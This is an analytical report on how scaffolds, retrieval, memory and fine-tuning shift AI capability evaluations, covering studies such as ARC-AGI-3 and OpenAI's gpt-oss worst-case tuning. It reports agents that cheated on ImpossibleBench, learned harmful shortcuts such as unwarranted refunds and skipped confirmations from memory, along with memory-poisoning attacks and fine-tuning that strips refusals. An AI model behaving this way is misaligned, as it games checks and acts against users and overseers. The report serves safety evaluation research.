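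A single run can give a misleading comparison of scaffolds. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference when that run is considered alone.

Liu and Han found large differences for particular pairings of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard bugs, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. In the four comparisons of OpenCode with another scaffold on the two Qwen models, the data can't rule out a gap of more than 5 points. So the study shows only that a result for one model may reverse for another, not that scaffolds never matter.

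If rerunning an unchanged setup alters 13% of individual outcomes on the 100 bugs in the table above too, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two of the table's averages by about 2.5 points. Gains of 8.5 to 13 points would then almost certainly be real, while Kimi K2.6's last 1.5 points could easily be noise.

A smaller comparison reached much the same conclusion as Liu and Han. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each, and found that the same model's score differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Token use varied far more, with one scaffold using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. This affects what a system can achieve, because a user with a fixed budget can run many more attempts in the cheaper scaffold.

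Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) give the lowest estimate of the scaffold's importance in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of a harder software benchmark. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success and failure, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run.

But a share of variance can make a useful difference look negligible. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time in one scaffold and 50% in another, most users would care about the 10-point difference. Yet it would account for only 1% of the variance in individual outcomes, because both scaffolds produce many successes and many failures. Even the leaderboard's drop from 68% to 34% would account for only about 12%. So the 0.3% figure and the 34-point drop conflict less than they seem to.

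The models in this test also had little room to improve. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added 5 points to either. Inkling, the weakest of the three, solved between 84.1% and 91.6%. A dangerous-capability test is usually most reassuring when the score is low, and near-perfect scores on software repair are weak evidence about how much a scaffold could raise a low score.

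*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) included more models below the ceiling, testing ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher scores tended to depend less on the scaffold. However, Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the best and worst of seven scaffolds would differ somewhat by chance even if all seven were equally good. The scores include partial credit. When Yao and colleagues counted only perfect results, the gap for GLM-5.3 grew to 13.5 points.

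An average score can also hide changes in which tasks a system solves. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model, even where no scaffold is better overall. If so, a user who picks a suitable scaffold for each task could get better results than any single score suggests.

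Liu and Han looked for such an effect and did not find it. In 12 cases, exactly one of two scaffolds solved a given task in each of the two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in the other seven, which is about what chance would produce. However, 12 cases is a small sample, and the leaderboard's scaffolds may differ more from one another than the three that Liu and Han compared.

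### Replacing a scaffold and supplying a missing part

The large effects may come from adding a part the system lacked, and the small ones from replacing one working scaffold with another. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let a model run commands, read the output and try again, so switching between them adds little that the system couldn't already do. If this explanation is right, switching should help on some tasks and hurt on others, much as a rerun does. Removing a part that has no substitute should mostly turn successes into failures.

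Liu and Han's early runs, in which agents could reach the internet, give a rough test of the effect of web access. The bugs came from public projects, so their fixes were public too. In 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix. Of those trials, 96% passed, compared with 71% of trials in which the agent never used the network. Liu and Han discarded the early runs and repeated the study offline, because looking up a fix reveals little about an agent's skill at repair. But someone who only wants a working repair would count the lookup as a success.

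The 25-point difference is probably not a good estimate of what web access adds, since the agents decided when to search and may have searched on different kinds of task. Dan and colleagues compare the same tasks with and without the leak. One leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them when the team blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code. They also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate revision of the benchmark, in which closing such leaks turned 186 of one model's successes into failures and only 15 failures into successes. A rerun or an ordinary change of scaffold would not produce such a lopsided result.

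An added tool makes a difference only if the model uses it. Claude models had access to the published fix in Liu and Han's study but fetched it in only 4 of 445 trials. A model that ignores a tool in one test might use it after a different instruction.

Removing part of a scaffold made almost no difference when the model had a substitute for it. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one run and the command line in another. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard bugs both times. Removing tools can even help. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Routine scaffold updates may also make little difference. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with a fixed model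 and found no significant gain.

OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B also seem to involve a missing feature. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the larger set, 34 OpenCode trials ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han reran the affected tasks with a higher length limit, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This supports the explanation, although a gain of this size could still be chance (p = 0.076).

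Other results are harder to explain by a scaffold's components. In Vats and Golev's comparison, a scaffold called Goose did about as well as its rivals with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, so it presumably has all the usual components. But in Yao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode. They attribute the failures partly to poor compatibility between the model and the tools. OpenCode was the best of the seven scaffolds they tested with this model, but Liu and Han found it the worst of three with the same model on software bugs. The adapter between scaffold and benchmark also matters. Zheng and colleagues got 19.1% from one scaffold with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

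Whether a part is missing depends on the model and the task as well as the scaffold. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because after seeing a large gap one can always say that something was missing. A fair test would list in advance what each scaffold supplies to a particular model, predict which removals will matter, and run every configuration more than once. Zhang, Xu and colleagues came closest to this with their three scaffolds, but they added several parts at each stage and limited each run to 50 steps. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, and with one of their models the agents took about 90 to 140 on a hard bug. A wasted step uses up a larger share of a short run, so the 50-step limit may have enlarged the gains from retrying and checking.

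In an extreme case, the scaffold can account for nearly all of an agent's benchmark score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retries failed requests, reads every page, removes duplicates and submits the result. With this scaffold, two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.

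The new scoring explains part of this spread, because the old method gave invented records the same marks as correct ones. Some models may also have scored zero because they had trouble copying out the records, not because they made bad decisions. Even so, all seven models tested both ways had submitted identical data in the original scaffold. A test without that scaffold would badly underestimate what a weak model can deliver with it.

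Most of that system's ability came from the programmer, who already knew how to collect the records and wrote down the procedure. This kind of scaffold can give a weak model only the expertise that someone has put into the scaffold, which limits the danger where few people have that expertise. By contrast, whoever writes a general loop that runs commands, returns the results and retries doesn't need to know anything about the task.

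## Retrieval and memory

Retrieval can also let a system draw expertise from documents, and memory can let it draw on its own earlier work, without a programmer writing that expertise into the scaffold. Neither changes the model's weights, yet in 2026 two memory settings tripled a leading model's score on a well-known test. Document stores and memories also keep changing while people use the system, so it can come to differ from the evaluated configuration even if no one releases an update.

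### How retrieval works

Retrieval usually takes three steps. First, software builds an index by cutting the documents into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Second, when a question arrives, the software converts it the same way and searches for the passages with the most similar lists. Some systems match keywords instead, or do both. Third, the software inserts the best few passages into the model's input next to the question, and the model processes them like any other text.

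Retrieval can combine a fact the model never learned with a skill it already has. Suppose a grower asks Fern about grey spots on the basil, and the search finds a page about the new mould that Fern's training did not cover. According to the page, the mould dies in dry air, and Fern works out which vents to open and for how long, which the page does not cover. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, lists similar reasons for using retrieval: a company can add its own documents and update the system's knowledge without retraining the model.

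Retrieval can also change which requests a model will carry out. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven language models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval can make models less safe, even when both the model and the documents are safe. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found the same tendency in tests of refusal, bias and harmful output. It attributes the change mainly to the presence of retrieved text rather than its amount or accuracy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* is designed to test such explanations by comparing no retrieval, random passages, passages on the topic and passages with the exact answer.

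These losses matter less for a dangerous-capability test than for a test of safeguards. If testers have already used a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, as OpenAI's framework requires, retrieval can't add much by weakening refusals, though it can still add facts.

### What a memory can keep

The simplest form of memory is a file of notes. The model writes down what seems worth keeping, and the scaffold later puts the notes back into the model's input. A finding from the first hour can then help in the fifth, but only if the model identified it as important and wrote it down.

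Many current models also produce private reasoning before each reply. Software can discard this reasoning after every call or pass it back to the model with the next one. Passing it back preserves the plans and rejected guesses behind an action as well as the action.

When a long task fills the model's context window, the software can drop the oldest messages (truncation) or replace the history with a summary (compaction). A summary can keep an early discovery that truncation would lose.

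A system can also store procedures. Once Fern has written a program that balances the humidity in three bays, the scaffold can save it and run it again next week. A later job can then start from a working method that an earlier job produced. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) lists other forms of memory that researchers have tried, from complete records of earlier runs to general rules that a model extracts from them.

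### The ARC-AGI-3 results

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games of the same name from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems learn in unfamiliar settings. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games and kept 110 private, including a "semi-private" set of 55 that it uses to test commercial models.

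The score for each level is the number of actions a fairly good human player took divided by the number the system takes, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes these low scores largely to the official harness. The harness kept Sol's past moves and the brief notes that went with them but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per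 cell, that leaves room for about 42 screens, fewer than the roughly 50 actions a person takes to complete a late level in one of the games.

OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

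OpenAI ran this comparison itself. It didn't report a score with only one of the two settings on, so the comparison doesn't show which setting raised the score more. Because the score squares the ratio, a system can triple its score by finishing the same levels with 42% fewer actions, so Sol didn't necessarily solve three times as many levels.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. That headline's claim is doubtful because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones.

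In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for the semi-private games, with Astra set to different levels of reasoning effort (costs here are to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
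| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra had a memory in both harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward whatever notes a model keeps, and Astra's were very good, with their own shorthand for objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. One entry recorded the turn, the player's position and the fact that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between calls, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long histories. The weights and games were the same in both harnesses. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize gives models no extra tools, such as code execution, unless it says so.

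The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low setting. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, but six large gaps in the same direction are very unlikely to be chance. The better results were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game and the 62.7% run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

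The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. The memory settings added another 36 points at the same effort.

If Astra produces no private reasoning at the setting in the table's bottom row, the adapter has none to preserve, and the 61-point gain must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it did its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

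### Whether memory revealed an ability or joined several

One interpretation of these results is that the model already had the ability. Neither memory setting contains anything about the games, and Astra already solved many levels with only its own notes. Quite different additions have also produced high scores. For example, NVIDIA put Claude Opus 5 into AVO, an agent system it had developed for software engineering, and the system finished all 183 levels of the public games, scoring 100%. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA warns that the run doesn't isolate what the memory contributed, and that the gap between 100% and the model's official score of about 30% doesn't measure what AVO adds.

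On the other reading, memory combined several abilities into one that the earlier system lacked. To finish a late level, a system must discover one rule, discover another several levels later, and plan with both. A model that forgets each rule after discovering it can't plan with both. In Spera's terms, discovery and retention are joint conditions. Retention isn't enough by itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of only 5.2% on the public games for OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution, running the older Claude Opus 4.7.

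The two readings are compatible. The weights of Sol and Astra could already support the discoveries and the planning, so in that sense memory revealed an ability. But the configuration that kept losing its discoveries could not use them together, so memory also added an ability.

To measure how much of the gain came from carrying over earlier findings, testers could start a model on the last level of a game with only an accurate page of rules from the earlier levels. If it did as well as a model with its full memory, those findings were all that had been missing, while a worse result would mean that the preserved reasoning contributed something the rules leave out. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports such a run.

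ARC-AGI-3 is a puzzle benchmark and does not measure dangerous capabilities. Its rules never change within a game, every game has a definite goal, and ARC Prize says that it does not represent the complexity of the real world. The results do not show how much memory would help with a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure, where an early finding may be wrong or out of date by the time the system uses it. They do show a clear case of a test configuration that was weaker than the product, because the official test left out the two settings that anyone using Sol in ChatGPT already had.

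### Agents that learn from their own work

In ARC-AGI-3, the memory has to last for one game. Other agents carry lessons from one task to the next while their weights stay fixed. The agent in *ReasoningBank* (2025) works on websites and software and begins with an empty memory. After each task, it judges without outside feedback whether it succeeded, then turns the record of its work into short items with a title, a description and some advice. It retrieves relevant items for later tasks.

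*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) measured the effect of stored procedures on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, could edit its own prompt, save facts, write small programs and create helper agents. A second process periodically reread the record and corrected all four. None of these changes required a restart within a game. The system scored 20.5% for $774, while the same model in Hermes, another agent harness, scored 8.25% for $5,674. Saved programs produced 62% of the first system's actions. The model could also save programs in Hermes, but it almost never did and kept writing similar ones from scratch.

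Hermes finished more levels, 70 against 64. Its score was lower because it averaged 15.3 times as many actions as a person on the levels it finished, compared with 1.5 times for Karten's system. Part of that difference arose because Karten stopped his own system on any level where it exceeded five times the human number of actions, while Hermes could go on much longer. But a level finished with more than five times the human number earns at most 4%, so the stopping rule probably explains little of the gap in score. Stored procedures let Karten's system use far fewer actions, but the experiment gives no sign that they let it reach levels that Hermes couldn't.

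For some tasks, updating a model's memory may improve performance more than training it further. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared the two approaches on four benchmarks. Adding experience to the input gave the largest gain of any single method, and combining this with further training gave the best results.

The same process can weaken a model's safety training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight coding model, practise on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had worked. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the success rate of the harmful requests from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the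 strategies as reference material raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

Nobody had attacked this agent or trained it on anything harmful. But the experiment compared it only with an agent that had no memory, so the result doesn't separate the effect of these strategies from the effect of any extra text. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* would suggest that the extra text was the cause. The experiment also measures willingness more than ability. The model could presumably write much of that code before it practised, so a tester who had suppressed its refusals might have found little change.

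Shao and colleagues also tested whether past success can teach an agent to take harmful shortcuts. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. With the history in their input, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the firm in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models tested took it without the history. The researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut tempting, so 60% is not a rate to expect in ordinary use.

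In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to please customers. Its safety score fell sharply at round 60. The researchers tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the exact timing is unreliable, but the logs show how a single event can change an agent's later behaviour.

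*The Memory Trap* (2026) found similar problems with ordinary requests. After a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agent later skipped it in tasks with much higher stakes. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. Most of the tests used one family of models, and the researchers designed the autonomy scenarios to bring out harm.

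Memory can make an agent more or less dangerous than the version testers examined, depending on which experiences it stores. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that remembered refusing harmful requests became safer, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks.

### How a system changes without an update

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) uses F for a model with fixed weights and Hₙ for everything around it, including its memory, after n interactions. Testers examine F with H₀, perhaps with an empty memory. A customer half a year later may be using F with H₅₀₀₀. The model's version number and weights are the same, but its input on an identical request may be quite different.

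Suppose Fern writes a note in April on how to free a stuck vent, the scaffold saves a program for mixing plant feed in May, and Fern records in June that orders under £200 need no signature. Each entry is useful and harmless on its own, but by July the system may be able to run the greenhouse for a week with no grower present, which its developer wanted to rule out. The same product in another greenhouse may still be unable to do this, because the vents there never stuck and the system has no note on how to free them.

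The changes can arrive months apart and still combine in the way Spera's joint conditions describe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, includes an attack, EvoBreak, in which experiences that are harmless separately become harmful when the agent recalls them together. In another attack, FragFuse, an attacker splits forbidden content across several memory entries, and the agent later combines them.

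Retrieval allows the same kind of change without any experience. When someone at the seed firm adds a manual to the archive, every system that searches the archive can use it that afternoon. Nobody has written new software, and the person who added the manual may not think of it as changing an AI system.

Drift doesn't always make a system more capable. An agent may store a mistake and repeat it. In an example from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a user reports that caffeine relieved a headache, and the agent stores this as general advice. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that revises stored lessons after each task, based on what happened when the agent used them. It outperformed other memory methods on three benchmarks. Better correction should make memories more reliable and so make the system more capable.

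Evaluators can easily mistake other changes for the effects of memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an email agent whose risk changed over time because the emails it received had changed. To isolate the effect of memory, the study copies the memory after shorter and longer periods of use and tests the agent on the same questions with each copy, without letting the test alter the memory. A developer could use this method to track a product's drift, but only with access to the memories, which it usually lacks when a customer's own scaffold stores them.

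## Fine-tuning

A model stores what it learns from fine-tuning in its weights, so it doesn't need notes or lookup to use that learning in later sessions. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to make better use of a tool it already has. In 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous one of its models could become if someone trained it for biology or hacking with access to tools.

### Two ways to train a finished model

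Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. The growers' club could turn each of its 3,000 greenhouse logs into such examples, pairing the readings at a given hour with what the grower did next. Training adjusts Fern's weights so that the grower's action becomes more probable. For an input x and an example answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, it reduces this quantity, called the loss:

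L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If Fern gives the next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.1. The loss measures how closely Fern imitates the grower, whether or not the grower's decision saved the plants.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program scores the result. For example, Fern might repeatedly run a simulated greenhouse for a day, and training then makes the actions in its high-scoring attempts more likely. This doesn't require examples of the right actions, but the score has to be reliable and the model has to succeed sometimes. Suppose Fern gets 64 attempts at a task that it can only pass or fail. If its success rate is 1 in 1,000, it has about a 6% chance of passing at least once,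 but at 1 in 10 it is almost certain to. A tool or a few supervised examples that raise the initial success rate can therefore make reinforcement learning work on a task where it would otherwise fail.

### What the training adds

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. A model may be able to do a task but refuse, answer too briefly or stop early, and a little training can change this behavior. Safety training mostly makes a model decline certain requests and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a small amount of further training can undo it.

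Fine-tuning can also add knowledge or skill. If the club's logs describe the new mould, Fern can learn from them to recognise it. Fine-tuning can teach Fern to work with a particular tool or scaffold as well. Fern might learn to check a second thermometer when the first looks wrong, and to write requests in the exact form the seed firm's program requires.

A tester can partly separate these effects. One control is a copy of the model trained on the same amount of unrelated material. If the copy improves as much, the subject matter of the training probably didn't cause the gain. Testing the model on facts left out of the training examples shows whether it learned a general skill or only the examples. If the gain disappears in a different scaffold, it depended on the pairing of model and scaffold. Real training runs often produce all three effects at once.

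### Hosted models and open weights

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service runs the training itself, so it can reject suspicious examples, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw it. Customers can use only the training methods the developer offers, whereas someone with open weights can use any method, including reinforcement learning with tools, for as long as they can pay for the computing.

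*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models leaves the main problem unsolved, because fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training of hosted models. It cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on a handful of examples weakened the safety training of both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. This is a good argument against treating hosted fine-tuning as safe, but hosted fine-tuning is still easier to control because the developer runs the service.

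*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Screening the examples for harmful content is therefore not enough to prevent this. EU law may not cover such changes, because under European Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant.

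### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and a smaller one. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

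The team first trained the model to stop refusing. This brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left its general abilities intact. The team then used reinforcement learning to make a biology version and a cybersecurity version. The biology version was trained on biology questions and on finding errors in laboratory protocols, with a web browser it could use while reasoning. The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles with a command line, standard security software and a browser. The team blocked websites that published the solutions.

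The main comparison was OpenAI's closed model o3, which had fallen short of High in both areas. In biology, Wallace and colleagues also compared the tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking:

| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
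| Errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

On four further tests they ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It remained below the human experts on ProtocolQA despite the practice with faulty protocols. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3 on tacit knowledge, while the study puts the tuned model one point above o3. The two figures may describe different versions of the model, but the gap with o3 is small in both cases.

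The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level puzzles, which the team had kept out of training, the tuned version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error and both scored below o3. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. The team also tried supervised training on a stronger model's successes and let the model choose among several possible next moves, but neither added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least once.

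According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either area.

### Why the study tests a combination

Wallace and colleagues scored answers that the model reached by browsing, so it could learn when to search and how to use what it found. The resulting system combined open weights, the removal of refusals, training in the subject and a browser, much as a capable attacker might. Testing the tuned model without a browser would have shown what it could recall, and testing the original model with one would have shown what it could find without the extra training.

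They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the end of refusals. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, even after training with the browser. It found something that helped it progress by browsing only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. In terms of the earlier five-step arithmetic, training on cybersecurity puzzles improved steps other than the weakest.

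The study covered only a few combinations. The biology and cybersecurity versions were separate models, so the study doesn't show what a single model with both kinds of training could do. The scaffolds were simple, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that scaffolds that track progress and delegate to helper agents have raised scores in other work. They also say that larger and more varied training data, and further training on documents that OpenAI had filtered out, could make the model more capable. But they didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

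### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and published an account in October 2025. It examined a draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run with another model, o4-mini. Its job was to judge whether the experiments could show that a malicious actor might push gpt-oss-120b past the High threshold. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

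METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. If the tuned gpt-oss had exceeded the baseline on this test too, the case for a High rating would have been much stronger. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added the practice with faulty protocols at METR's suggestion. METR also urgently requested plots showing how scores change with more inference-time compute, clearer assumptions about the attacker, and figures that separate refusals from inability. METR considers these five requests met. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table counts eight.

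METR's sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for a High rating, and OpenAI met it only in part. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. It has since treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, even though Astra missed the threshold on what appears to be the same protocol test. So a model can fail that test and still be rated High, and outsiders can't tell how much failing it counted in favour of gpt-oss.

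The review also left out actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up intended no harm, a later attacker would start from a much better model than the one OpenAI tested.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

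### What the study implies for later models

Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal methods, which few attackers could match in 2025, so their result is more convincing than a quick attempt by outsiders would be. But it is one team's result on one model, using that year's data and methods. Later attackers can use better methods on the same weights.

A stronger model might also gain more from the same training. Specialised practice had little effect on gpt-oss in cybersecurity partly because general weaknesses kept ruining its attempts. A newer model that manages its time and tools well could benefit more from the practice. It might instead gain less, because it may already have learned most of what such practice teaches. The 2025 study doesn't show which is more likely.

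No developer seems to have published a comparable study of a 2026 open-weight model. NIST, the American standards institute, has tested Kimi K3, a successor to one of the comparison models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed gives 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, and reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack. It also reports that on 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. These results measure the capabilities someone fine-tuning a 2026 model would start with, not how much fine-tuning would add.

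OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, a hosted model for security researchers, gives some indirect evidence about specialisation. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI rated it High but not Critical, the same as its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reports that it did worse than Sol at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, so specialisation evidently doesn't improve everything. OpenAI attributes the worse result to shorter, less detailed write-ups. But OpenAI built this model for defenders and didn't try to make it as dangerous as possible. High is also a broad category, so a model can improve a good deal without leaving it.

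Wallace and colleagues point out that if every developer shows only that its release adds little to what is already available, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single one appearing to matter. The argument for gpt-oss also relied on an absolute standard, o3's rating, and a later release would need a similar standard.

### Restoring knowledge left out of training

Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. This should be harder to undo than a refusal, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge. The difficulty depends on how much the developer removed. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without these cuts. Wallace and colleagues conclude that restoring the data might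 not give an attacker quick gains.

Stricter filtering has more effect. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered dual-use biology out of the training data of language models, and the models resisted more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that undoing this safeguard would still cost less than $100 in computing for an attacker who already has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a model.

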